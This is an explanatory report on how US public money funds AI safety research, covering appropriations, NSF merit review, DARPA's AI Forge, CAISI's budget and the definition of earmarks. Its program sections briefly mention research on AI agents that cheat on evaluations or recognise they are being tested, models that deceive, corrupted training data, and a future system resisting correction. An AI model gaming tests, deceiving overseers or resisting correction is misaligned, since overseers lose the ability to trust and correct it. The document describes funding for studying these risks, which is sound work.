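# Government funding for AI safety research and its protection from political earmarking

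## How public money becomes a research grant

AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. It covers alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a trained model), robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile) and testing. The companies that build the most capable systems do much of this work themselves, but governments have two reasons to fund more. First, safety knowledge is a public good. Once a laboratory publishes a better test for dangerous behavior, every developer can use it, including rivals, so each company tends to spend less on safety research than the research is worth to society. Second, developers have a commercial stake in the results of tests on their own products. University groups that depend on public grants have less of a stake,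 though they usually also have less access to the newest models.

Federal research money in the United States comes from many agencies. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office, explains in *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) that each agency pays mostly for research that serves its own mission. Funding for AI safety research therefore has to come from several agencies' budgets. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university research outside medicine, is the easiest to follow because it publishes a detailed description of how it chooses grants.

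Every grant requires three decisions: how much to spend, what subject to fund, and who receives the money. Different people can make each one. If Congress sets aside $20 million for interpretability research and a university in Ohio receives $600,000 of it, Congress has chosen the amount and the subject, but someone else may have chosen the university. Few would deny that elected politicians should set the amount, since it is taxpayers' money. People disagree about whether politicians should also choose the subject or the recipients.

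### Setting the budget

The process starts with an authorization, a law that creates a program or agency and may suggest a budget for it. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) stresses that an authorization supplies no money by itself, and that Congress does not have to fund everything it has authorized. Legislators can use an authorization to create an AI safety program, define its purpose and set who may apply. They can also narrow the range of recipients without naming any. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, for example, bars NSF money from universities that have a contract with a Confucius Institute (a language and culture center backed by the Chinese government), unless the NSF director grants a waiver.

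The same act shows that Congress can provide much less money than it authorizes. It authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years (Widder, *TIP Was Sold as an Addition*, 2026), but the agency's main research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024. For fiscal year 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the authorized total was $17.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The president requested $3.9 billion, and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion.

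The president's request is the second step. Each agency drafts a budget, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, revises and approves. The request is due in Congress by the first Monday in February. It isn't binding, but the committees start from it, and it can influence which subjects are funded as well as how much money they get. The 2026 request would have cut NSF's budget by 57 percent while raising its spending on AI of all kinds by 3 percent, to $655 million. Congress refused most of the cut. The pattern is repeating for fiscal year 2027. The president sought about $4 billion for NSF, and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion (FABBS, *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF*, 2026). Senate appropriators proposed a modest increase over the current level (McKenzie, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, 2026).

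An appropriation is the law that lets an agency spend a stated sum, usually for one year. Congress writes 12 regular appropriations bills, each with its own subcommittee in the House and in the Senate. NSF falls under the bill for commerce, justice and science. The subcommittee's chair writes a first draft, the subcommittee and then the full committee amend it, and both chambers must pass the same text before the president can sign it. The law gives a lump sum to each of an agency's accounts, sometimes with subdivisions and conditions. NSF has six accounts, and the one for research holds most of the money. The amount, purpose and time period are legally binding, so with limited exceptions the executive branch may not spend more or less than the sum or use it for something else.

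Members of Congress who do not sit on the appropriations committees can file requests with them. Saturno and Lynch describe three kinds, which match the three decisions fairly closely. In a programmatic request, a member asks for support, or a specific sum, for a program. In a language request, the member asks for wording in the bill or the committee's report, which can specify topics for an agency to pursue. In a request for "community project funding" (the House's term) or "congressionally directed spending" (the Senate's), the member asks for money for a named state, local government or nonprofit. Such funding is commonly called an earmark, meaning money that a legislator directs to a particular recipient or place outside a competition.

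Much of the detail about how to spend the money is not in the law itself. The committees attach a written report to each bill, and a joint explanatory statement accompanies the final version. This report language is legally binding only if the act incorporates it by reference, which Congress sometimes does. Agencies tend to follow it anyway, and have reason to, because the same committees will write next year's budget. For NSF, Congress generally appropriates by account and puts directions about particular programs in the explanatory statement, so a legislator who wanted the agency to spend more on AI safety would probably try to add a sentence there. A sentence that set aside a sum for the subject and left the choice of grantees open would create a program line, while one that named a university as the recipient would be an earmark.

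After the president signs the spending bill, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) apportions the money, releasing it by time period, function or program. The agency draws up a spending plan that divides each account among its activities. Agencies can usually move money within an account, which is called reprogramming, though they must often notify the congressional committees first. They can move money between accounts only if a law allows it.

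The subjects that receive funding can change considerably at this stage. Widder compares NSF's research account in 2024 and 2026, which had the same total in both years. Funding for the directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46 percent, while combined funding for the six older research directorates, including computer science, fell by 16 percent. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5 percent below its 2024 level, but all six did.

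An agency can also end up spending less than Congress voted for, despite the rule against it. In 2025 Congress labeled $234 million for NSF's large research facilities as emergency funding, and President Trump canceled it by declining to agree that there was an emergency. The American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) reported that NSF had left $1 billion unspent. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026), reported that $1.4 billion was withheld over the year, or about a fifth of the agency's main research budget.

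### Choosing the grants

The agency next publishes calls for proposals. In August 2026 NSF issued 12 of them, worth more than $1.5 billion in total. The officials who write a call narrow a broad subject to a specific one, so "AI safety" in a committee report might become a competition for work on testing language models or on the mathematics of robust learning. Politicians have indirect influence over the calls because the president nominates the NSF director and the Senate confirms the choice. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), who was performing the director's duties, announced that NSF was consolidating its calls and described the agency's direction as consistent with the White House's research priorities. NSF still had no confirmed director in late November. AIP reported in *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) that a Senate committee chair had canceled the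 vote on the president's nominee, and it expected the matter to pass to the next Senate.

Merit review, also called peer review, is the judging of proposals by outside experts against published criteria. A federal regulation, 2 CFR 200.205, quoted in OpenGrants' *Grant Funding Fundamentals*, obliges agencies to run such a process for discretionary awards, meaning those where the agency chooses among applicants. At NSF it works as follows:

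1. Researchers have at least 90 days from the announcement to write a proposal, which their university submits.
2. A program officer, an NSF scientist or engineer responsible for the field, checks that the proposal meets the rules and picks the reviewers, screening them for conflicts of interest.
3. The reviewers, working separately or as a panel, assess the proposal on two criteria: intellectual merit, and "broader impacts", meaning its potential benefit to society.
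4. The program officer weighs the reviews together with the balance of the whole portfolio, including its mix of approaches and of risk, and recommends an award or a rejection.
5. The division director, the officer's superior, approves or refuses.
6. A grants officer checks the finances and signs. Nobody else can commit the agency's money.

Reviewers advise, but agency staff decide which proposals to fund. Top scores from every reviewer are neither necessary nor sufficient for an award. According to NSF, researchers submit an average of 2.3 proposals for each award they receive.

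NSF has recently reduced the role of outside reviewers. It used to seek at least three in most cases. Under NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), in force since December 2025, two reviewers are enough, and one of them may be a staff member. The aim was to cut workload and backlogs, and staff reviews were meant for rare circumstances, according to the University of Utah's *Changes to NSF Peer Review Process*. For exploratory early-stage grants, which can now reach $400,000, NSF uses no external reviewers. With fewer outside reviews, the result depends more on the program officer and on anyone who can put pressure on that officer.

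Other agencies divide the work differently. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, separates its program staff from the review. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's funder of high-risk technology, a program manager takes expert advice but chooses and steers projects personally. This can be faster, and it lets one well-informed person back an idea that a panel would find odd, but it also means that a single official chooses who receives the money.

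None of these procedures gives a legislator a formal role in choosing who gets the grant. A legislator who wants the money to go to a particular university must either name it beforehand in the appropriation or the accompanying report, or informally pressure officials.

Agencies still make decisions about who receives money after a grant is signed. Researchers normally have to apply again when the grant's term ends, and the agency can terminate it before then. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes federal records which show that the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting office, initiated terminations across the National Science Foundation (NSF). The records also indicate that the White House flagged awards to cut. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) summarized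 a draft NSF rule in July 2026 that would have let the agency end awards because of "changes in priorities". NSF has dropped its plan for now, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026).

### When Congress misses its deadline

The fiscal year begins on October 1, but Congress has finished all its regular appropriations bills on time only four times since fiscal year 1977, most recently for 1997. Until it finishes, it passes continuing resolutions to keep agencies running, usually at the previous year's funding level. Most short-term resolutions forbid agencies to start new programs. An AI safety program that Congress authorized in the summer could therefore sit idle for months, even with broad support, until Congress passed a regular appropriation or made an exception for the program in the resolution.

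A continuing resolution can also set policy. The current one runs until December 11, 2026, and suspends a White House proposal to give political appointees authority over research grants, according to Kovac in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. The protection depends on the resolution, AIP notes, so Congress would have to renew the protection to be sure of keeping it.

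Sometimes Congress abandons the regular spending bills and passes a continuing resolution for the whole year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions* (2025), it has done this four times since 2000, and only the 2025 resolution covered all 12 bills. Such a year may contain no earmarks. A full-year resolution mostly refers back to last year's laws and does not list new projects, so the earmarks members requested for the current year lapse with the unfinished bills. Last year's earmarks would otherwise carry over and fund the same projects again, so Congress cancels them. The 2025 resolution declared that earlier earmarks "shall have no legal effect", as quoted in the Eno Center for Transportation's *The FY25 Year-Long CR*. The University of Maryland's *Congress Passes FY25 Continuing Resolution to Fund Federal Programs* (2025) describes how one campus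 lost projects that earlier drafts of the spending bills had included. Congress could write earmarks into a full-year resolution, but in recent decades it has not.

Besides dropping earmarks, recent full-year resolutions have come without new committee reports, so Congress also gives agencies less guidance on which subjects to fund. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *The Trump-Johnson Full-Year CR* (2025), a partisan attack on the 2025 measure, warned that hundreds of directives would lapse and that the president could redirect the money. The Eno Center for Transportation pointed out that Senate Democrats had voted to give George W. Bush the same latitude in 2007. Still, the warning had some substance. In May 2025 the senior Democrats on the two appropriations committees complained that several agencies had missed the legal deadline for their spending plans, and that some plans gave no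 figures for hundreds of programs. In January 2026, more than three months after the fiscal year had ended, the Congressional Research Service still could not obtain figures for how NSF had divided its 2025 research account among the sciences.

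## American programs that fund AI safety research

The United States has no single fund for AI safety research. Two federal competitions have had such research as their stated purpose. NSF opened the first in 2023, and DARPA and NSF launched the second, AI Forge, in 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing office, does its own research but doesn't award grants.

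| Program | Size | Subject | Who may apply | Who chooses recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023–24) | $20 million planned; $10.9 million announced in 2023 | Safety guarantees for systems that learn from data | US colleges, universities and some research nonprofits | NSF |
| AI Forge (from 2026) | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first round | Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness | US universities and military academies | A governing council |
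| CAISI | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | Testing, guidelines and standards | Nobody | Nobody |

### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In February 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF) opened a competition for research on the safety of learning-enabled systems, which are systems with a component that learns from data, such as chatbots, self-driving cars and power grid controllers. It had two private partners: Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that already supported AI safety research, and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with it. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set out a plan to spend $20 million over two years on about 18 projects. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones up to $1.5 million over four. Proposals for larger projects had to include an experiment on a real system, or NSF would return them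 unread.

The call defined safety research strictly. Applicants had to explain in plain English what "safe" meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would stay safe, and propose a way to check. NSF excluded proposals in which safety was a by-product of better performance on ordinary tasks, which kept general AI research from qualifying under a new label. It also excluded work on defending systems against attackers. The failures it wanted studied included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a major concern of alignment researchers.

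In 2023 NSF announced 11 projects worth $10.9 million. The money went to 15 institutions in 13 states, including Harvard and Princeton but also the University of Nebraska-Lincoln and Augusta University in Georgia. Most of the work concerned robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good outcomes). Only two projects were explicitly about generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, one at Harvard and the other shared by the University of California, Los Angeles and the University of Illinois. Part of the reason may be the program's emphasis on precise guarantees, which control engineers have studied for decades and which are much harder to give for a language model. Even with a carefully defined subject, applicants may have proposed the kind of research they already knew how to do.

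Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, so taxpayers paid for more than half of the program. The contribution most obviously affected the size and subject of the competition. NSF said the program built on goals it shared with the two donors, so private organizations took part in a decision that Congress and the agency usually make on their own. It's hard to know whether NSF would have run a competition on this subject without the donors.

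The donors, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, had less scope to favor particular applicants. NSF program directors managed the call and applied the agency's usual merit review criteria, with some additions. The donors' employees could not take part in any proposal, even by collaborating unpaid or writing a letter of support. Researchers who already held an Open Philanthropy grant could still apply, because the rule covered only employees. The last deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

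### AI Forge

The idea for AI Forge came from *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House's 2025 strategy. The plan recommended that DARPA lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, in collaboration with CAISI and NSF. The president's staff therefore chose the broad subject before any agency wrote a call for proposals.

The program's research roadmap, DARPA's *AI Forge*, divides those three areas into 15 challenges, five in each:

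- Under interpretability, one challenge is to find out why a system failed after a long series of steps when the investigator can't look inside it.
- Control covers ways to keep a system within the limits its operators set. It includes secure "sandboxes", closed environments that restrict what an AI agent can reach, and tests that an agent can't game by recognizing that it is in a test.
- Adversarial robustness covers defense against deliberate attack, for example by someone who plants corrupted files in a model's training data.

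NSF excluded security, the third of DARPA's three areas, in 2023. Its inclusion here is unsurprising because DARPA is part of the Pentagon, which expects enemies to attack its systems. But the difference shows how much the meaning of "AI safety research" depends on which agency runs the program.

DARPA invited universities to describe their capabilities in June 2026, and DARPA reports nearly 130 responses. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, published by the company that operates the program's online platform, selection then works as follows:

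1. A university joins the AI Forge Forum, the pool of institutions that can compete.
2. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the program, sends the members a call for proposals.
3. Each team submits a summary of up to five pages, and Riverside passes the submissions to the AI Forge Governing Council.
4. The council picks the teams that will present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
5. After the presentations, the council picks the winners.
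6. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university, and a 12-month project begins.
7. The team demonstrates its results to the council.

The council makes both cuts, so its membership matters a lot. GovSignals mentions a technical review but doesn't list a panel of outside academics or name the council's members. The slides in *Frontier AI for National Security*, by DARPA's program manager (Marge 2026), show DARPA as the lead and NSF as co-lead. Winning universities become subcontractors of Riverside and don't receive NSF grants, so NSF's merit review may not apply.

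Only US universities and military academies may lead a project. National laboratories and federally funded research centers can't take part. Independent nonprofits, which do a fair amount of AI safety research, can't lead either, though a university could ask to include one as a partner. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. Other foreign nationals can work on it, but they need government approval before the pitch stage. That could be an obstacle in computer science departments, where many doctoral students come from abroad.

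Each university may submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge. If two teams from the same campus apply, the council considers only the first valid submission. In practice, university administrators make a preliminary award decision, because they must sign a letter endorsing the team. The rule keeps the number of proposals manageable and improves the odds for smaller institutions, but it also excludes the second-best team at Berkeley, even if that team is better than the best team at most other universities. NSF's 2023 competition limited proposals per researcher instead of per institution.

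The projects are short, with fairly large budgets. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the June request for information, outlined plans for several awards a year of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round had a cap of $1.5 million, including overhead. The cap excludes computing costs because the program is meant to supply researchers with computing power and access to the most advanced models. This access may be worth more than the money to many university groups. Teams must release their results under a permissive open-source license, so any developer can use them.

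A year of funding suits a team that already has a promising method and wants to test it on a large model. It is much less suitable for developing a new theory of how models form goals, and a university that hires a doctoral student for such a project has to find other funding for the student's remaining years.

AI Forge had announced no awards by late November 2026. In late August its website showed 129 participating institutions and no active projects, and GovSignals' *AI Forge* described the first round as closed. On November 25 the forum's home page, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, listed no awards and still described a schedule for October 23 as forthcoming. The council may have chosen winners without announcing them, since subcontract negotiations come after selection. Nobody can judge the quality of the research until some projects finish.

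DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months, and the second set has nine challenges in four areas. The new area is AI assurance, which means gathering the evidence needed to keep trusting a system as conditions change. One new challenge concerns control over AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves. Frequent revision makes sense in a fast-moving field, but it also gives anyone involved in the revisions a chance to influence the research agenda twice a year.

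### The companies' part in the agenda

AI companies have a role in DARPA's Marge program. DARPA drew up the first 15 challenges after a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models), chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. DARPA doesn't mention any universities in its account of the workshop, although universities are meant to do the research. The companies also have places on Marge's Scientific Advisory Board, and DARPA told universities that company representatives might see the universities' responses to the June request.

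There are good reasons to involve the companies. Their staff see failures in the newest models months before outsiders do, and university researchers can waste years on problems that have disappeared or on methods that don't work at full scale. A company that helped choose a problem may also be more willing to use the solution. The companies can't lead projects, so helping to write the agenda is very different from awarding themselves a grant.

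DARPA argues that these problems "lack immediate commercial payoff", which leaves them underfunded. This is convincing for some of the challenges, since few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several levels of military classification without leaking secrets between them. It is less convincing for others, because a bank that gives an AI agent access to its accounts also wants a secure sandbox, and every developer has reason to fear corrupted training data. On those subjects, taxpayers may be paying for research that companies would eventually have had to do themselves. The research could still be worth funding because the results will be open to everyone, but that is a different argument from DARPA's.

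The more serious worry is a conflict of interest. DARPA tells companies that by joining they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems", meaning the tools for checking that a system does what its developer claims. If the government later uses those tools to decide which systems to buy or approve, the companies will have helped choose how it judges their products. Letting companies help set the agenda gives up some of the independence that justifies public funding.

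The companies don't appear to have written the list of challenges to protect themselves. It includes finding ways to diagnose a system's failures without the developer's cooperation and developing tests that probe models for deception, both of which could embarrass a company. If the list is biased, the bias is in its assumptions. It is meant to make AI dependable enough for military and intelligence agencies to use, and it includes little about when they shouldn't use it. DARPA simply takes the position that the benefits of continual learning, in which a system keeps changing as it operates, outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to solve the security problems. Many safety researchers would want to study that premise first. DARPA published the consensus without recording who had argued for what, so an outsider can't tell whether the companies or the military wanted this framing.

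Outside organizations also influenced the subject of NSF's 2023 competition, but NSF barred their employees from every proposal. AI Forge, by contrast, gives the companies a standing advisory role, and universities may include industry partners in their teams if Riverside approves. Publishing the members of the Governing Council and any advice the companies give on individual proposals would make it much easier to tell whether the companies influence more than the choice of subject.

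### CAISI's budget

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. It was recently renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration now refers to AI as "super intelligence".

For fiscal year 2026, Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI, according to the explanatory statement that accompanied the spending law, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. The statement also called for at least $55 million for AI research at NIST. The CAISI figure is a maximum, so NIST could give the office $4 million and still comply.

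CAISI also has no law of its own defining its duties or guaranteeing its existence. A bipartisan bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would provide one. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, twice the 2026 maximum. Obernolte said even this was too little for the work the bill assigns to the office. He proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the office could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but wanted to settle it later to avoid endangering the bill.

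The $20 million and $100 million figures are both authorizations, and the appropriations committees, which control the actual money, have different constraints. The House spending bill for 2027 would give NIST as a whole about $1 billion, $160 million less than in 2026 (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027*). It would also cut NSF, which co-leads AI Forge, by 20 percent (COSSA, *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis*, 2026). CAISI might still get an increase under such a bill, but only at the expense of NIST's other laboratories. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft in mid-November. Congress has not settled CAISI's figure for 2027, and under the stopgap law the office generally continues at last year's rate.

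None of this money is for research grants. NIST lists CAISI's duties as evaluating AI systems, writing guidelines, making voluntary testing agreements with developers and coordinating with other agencies. The budget pays for CAISI's own staff and their computing. If an expert costs $300,000 a year in salary, benefits and overhead, $10 million would pay for about 33 people, with nothing left over. A professor can't apply to CAISI for money to study interpretability. Britain's AI Security Institute does run a grant fund, the Alignment Project, to which professors there can apply.

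The office does produce research. Its staff have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a fairly central problem in alignment, and have assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They have also drafted guidance for measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what a person could do without it. NIST is taking comments on the draft until February 2027.

Because CAISI doesn't choose grantees, a legislator can't use its budget to reward a university back home. Politicians control it through its list of tasks instead. Under the current list, the office is supposed to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. This favors dangers that officials can test for today over others, such as the possibility that a future system will resist correction. The list also includes representing American interests against "burdensome and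 unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, which is trade policy. Not all of an increase in CAISI's budget would therefore go to safety research.

### How much the government spends in total

No official total exists for federal spending on AI safety research. Agencies report their spending on AI, but they don't separate safety from the rest, and doing so would be difficult.

It is not always clear whether a program funds AI safety research. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, for example, aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI. In July 2026 the department selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications in a $293 million competition, according to the University of Florida's *Department of Energy Genesis Mission grant to UF-led team*. The Florida project will use AI to develop stronger, more heat-resistant materials, which is plainly not safety research. Another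 winning project, at the University of Texas at Arlington, could reasonably be classified either way, because it will study whether operators of major scientific facilities can trust the AI systems they use (Lopez, 2026, *UTA selected for landmark DOE AI initiative*).

Relevant grants also come from programs whose names don't mention safety. The University of Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award* describes work with New York University on benchmarks for the robustness and accuracy of language models. This work fits the usual definition of safety research, but someone who counted only AI Forge would miss it. Classified work by the military and intelligence agencies wouldn't appear in any public count.

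Estimates of annual spending also depend on how an analyst dates the grants. If the analyst counts the 11 NSF projects in the year they were announced, they add $10.9 million to 2023 and nothing to later years. If the analyst spreads the same money over the three or four years that the projects last, it comes to about $3 million a year, and some of it is still paying for research in 2026. The $10.9 million also includes Open Philanthropy's share, which isn't government money.

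AI Forge provides computing and model access in addition to its cash awards. The National AI Research Resource, a pilot program that began in 2024, gives academics computing power and data, and the House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June 2026 to make it permanent. Safety researchers can use the resource, but it isn't reserved for them.

Programs whose stated purpose is safety or testing would cost roughly $18 million to $40 million in a full year of operation. CAISI accounts for at most $10 million of that. DARPA expects to make "several" AI Forge awards a year; if that means 5 to 20 awards at the first-round cap of $1.5 million, they would cost $7.5 million to $30 million. For fiscal year 2026, when AI Forge announced no awards, the total is $10 million or less, plus the cost of setting up AI Forge.

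The number of AI Forge awards is a guess. The estimate leaves out classified work and the scattered grants, so the true total is probably higher. Including the rest of NIST's AI research, much of which concerns measurement in general, would raise it further. But the estimate also counts everything CAISI does as safety research, including its assessments of foreign competitors. Even the top of the range is less than a seventh of what the Department of Energy awarded in that single Genesis Mission competition.

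Because there is no official total for AI safety funding, a congressional committee that sets aside $50 million for it can't easily check whether the agency has started new research or relabeled projects it was already funding. NSF partly addressed this problem in its 2023 call by stating what didn't count as safety research. A committee could ask for a similar definition, with annual figures, when it creates a program line.

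## What counts as an earmark

People in Washington often use "earmark" for almost any sum that Congress sets aside, including funding for programs whose grantees an agency chooses. Congress's rules define the term more narrowly. The difference matters because legislators have to request earmarks publicly, whereas some other ways of steering money leave no record of who asked.

### The definition in the rules

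The House definition is in clause 9 of its Rule XXI, reproduced in Budget Counsel's *Clause 9 of Rule XXI*. The Senate's Rule XLIV, printed in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 113th Congress*, defines a "congressionally directed spending item" in almost the same words. An item has to meet five conditions:

1. It appears in a bill or in the report that accompanies one.
2. It is there "primarily at the request of" a member of Congress.
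3. It provides, authorizes or recommends a specific amount of money.
4. The money is for a particular entity, or for a particular state, locality or congressional district.
5. The recipient gets it "other than through a statutory or administrative formula-driven or competitive award process". (A formula might divide money among states by population, for example.)

An earmark can be a recommendation that isn't legally binding, and it can name a place instead of a recipient.

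The condition about who asked for the money is the hardest to check. If the president's budget proposes money for a particular laboratory and Congress agrees, the item isn't an earmark, although the laboratory still gets the money without competing for it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*, the explanatory statement for fiscal year 2026, contains a borderline case: $10 million for a robotics center at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. The item specifies a sum and a place, but the money is in NASA's space technology budget, while NASA's officially listed earmarks come out of a different account. Whether it is an earmark depends on who asked for it and whether a federal facility counts as a recipient.

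The Congressional Research Service's *Earmark Disclosure Rules in the House* (2026) explains that each committee uses its discretion to decide what is an earmark, guided by the definition and past practice. House members can object to a bill that comes without a list of earmarks or a statement that it has none, but they can't object that the list or statement is wrong. The House rule doesn't apply to some legislation, including bills passed under suspension of the rules (a fast-track procedure) and most floor amendments.

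### Other ways to steer money

A program line doesn't meet the definition of an earmark because it doesn't single out a recipient. The 2026 statement gives NSF $30 million for the National AI Research Resource and up to $200 million for its Regional Innovation Engines. Congress chose those subjects and sums, and NSF runs the programs.

Report language that "encourages" an agency to do something usually doesn't count as an earmark because it specifies no amount. In 2025, House appropriators encouraged NSF to give at least one mid-scale infrastructure award to an institution in an EPSCoR state, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). EPSCoR, the Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research, is for states that win few federal research grants. NSF could decline, but the final statement instructed agencies to comply with the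 language in the House and Senate reports unless the statement or the act overrode it. An official would therefore need some confidence to ignore the encouragement.

EPSCoR is a set-aside, and Congress gave NSF $250 million for it in 2026. Congress also provided $25 million for research at historically Black colleges and universities. These programs greatly limit who can apply, and the EPSCoR money obviously appeals to senators from the states that qualify. They aren't earmarks, though, because many institutions are eligible and no legislator picks among them.

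Eligibility rules can be much narrower. The Justice Department's part of the 2026 statement reserves $12 million for local nonprofits that work to prevent drug abuse, with priority for those whose approach includes "investigations, treatment, and education". Many nonprofits offer treatment or education, but few help investigate drug crimes. The department still selects the grantees, so this is formally a program line. If a grant's criteria were so specific that only one organization met them, the department would have no real choice of grantee.

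Private letters and telephone calls, sometimes known as lettermarking and phonemarking, are the least visible method. A senator who calls an agency to praise a university's proposal has put nothing in a bill or report, so a committee has nothing to list. The agency official can refuse to fund the proposal. Anyone can look up who requested an earmark, but voters and rival applicants will probably never hear about the call.

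### One sum, five wordings

Suppose that a senator from Nebraska, an EPSCoR state, wants $5 million for AI safety testing and hopes that some of it will go to Prairie State University, an invented institution with a laboratory that tests AI in farm machinery. The senator could ask the committee for any of these:

| Wording | Type | Earmark? | Who chooses the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$5,000,000 for research on AI safety testing, awarded by merit review" | Program line | No | NSF |
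| "$5,000,000 for research on AI safety testing, awarded by merit review to institutions in EPSCoR states" | Set-aside | No | NSF, from a smaller field |
| "$5,000,000 for research on AI safety testing, awarded by merit review. The committee encourages NSF to support a university center that tests AI in farm machinery" | Program line with encouraging language | No | NSF, under some pressure |
| "$5,000,000 for a competitive award to a public university on the Great Plains with a laboratory that tests AI in farm machinery" | Tailored eligibility rule | Not on paper | NSF on paper; Congress if only one university qualifies |
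| "$5,000,000 to Prairie State University for AI safety testing" | Earmark | Yes | Congress |

In the open competition, Prairie State has to beat Berkeley and MIT. The EPSCoR version excludes both but leaves plenty of competitors, some of which may have stronger proposals. Under the encouraging language, NSF could give Prairie State a small grant and spend the rest elsewhere, or reject its proposal as too weak.

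The tailored rule is the most troublesome. If Prairie State has the only such laboratory on the Great Plains, it will get the $5 million as surely as if the committee had named it. But because the award is formally competitive, the committee could leave it off the list of earmarks. A committee that cared about the purpose of the earmark rule would list the award, though the House procedure wouldn't require it.

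Small edits can change whether the text counts as an earmark. "The committee urges NSF to fund the AI testing laboratory at Prairie State University" names the recipient but specifies no amount, so it falls outside the definition. "$5,000,000 for AI safety testing in Nebraska" names no recipient, but it is an earmark unless a competition or formula determines who gets the money. The senator could also leave the open competition unchanged and try to influence the award by telephoning NSF after the proposals arrive.

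### Is CAISI's $10 million an earmark?

*NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026), an article in a grant newsletter, describes the 2026 spending law as containing "an earmark" of $55 million for AI work at NIST, including $10 million for CAISI.

The statement lists every earmark in a separate table, with the name of the member who requested it. The CAISI money appears in the ordinary text about NIST's budget, with no member named. It does resemble an earmark in that the statement specifies the amount and the office that will spend it, and CAISI didn't have to compete for it. A member may well have lobbied for the money, but members do that for many programs.

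The stronger reason to count CAISI's $10 million as a program line rather than an earmark is that CAISI awards no grants, so the money stays inside NIST, the agency that receives the appropriation. If funding a federal office made a line an earmark, the $24 million that the same law provides for NSF's inspector general would be one too, along with most of the federal budget.

Because CAISI's funding isn't classed as an earmark, CAISI could continue under a full-year continuing resolution, when earmarks normally lapse, and a future ban on earmarks wouldn't affect it.

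### The ban and the return

Earmarks are much older than the current rules, but they multiplied from the 1980s onward, as universities and towns began to hire lobbyists to obtain them. By the mid-2000s there were thousands a year. Congress first responded by requiring disclosure. The House adopted its rule in January 2007, and the Senate's became law that September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House and Senate Procedural Rules Concerning Earmark Disclosure*. In January 2008 President George W. Bush ordered agencies not to spend money on earmarks that appeared only in committee reports. The order gives Congress a reason to write the lists into law, and in 2026 Congress incorporated the Justice Department's project lists into the act by reference.

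In 2011, the parties and committees in Congress banned earmarks as a matter of their own policy, not through law or the rules of either chamber. The leadership enforced the ban by controlling which bills reached the floor. That made the ban easy to abandon, and House appropriators invited earmark requests again in February 2021. Senate appropriators followed in April.

Legislators gave the revived earmarks new names and more conditions. Members of both chambers must request each earmark in writing, state its purpose and recipient, and certify that they have no financial interest in it. The certification also covers the member's spouse in the House and close family in the Senate. The House Appropriations Committee also wants evidence of community support. One House member's *FY27 Community Project Funding Resource Guide* (2026) tells applicants to supply letters from local elected leaders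 and press articles about the need for the project. The member could submit up to 20 requests and warned that the committee might fund only a handful.

The Senate's conditions are in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Reforms and Regulations for Congressionally Directed Spending in Fiscal Year 2026*:

- Earmarks can't exceed 1 percent of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year.
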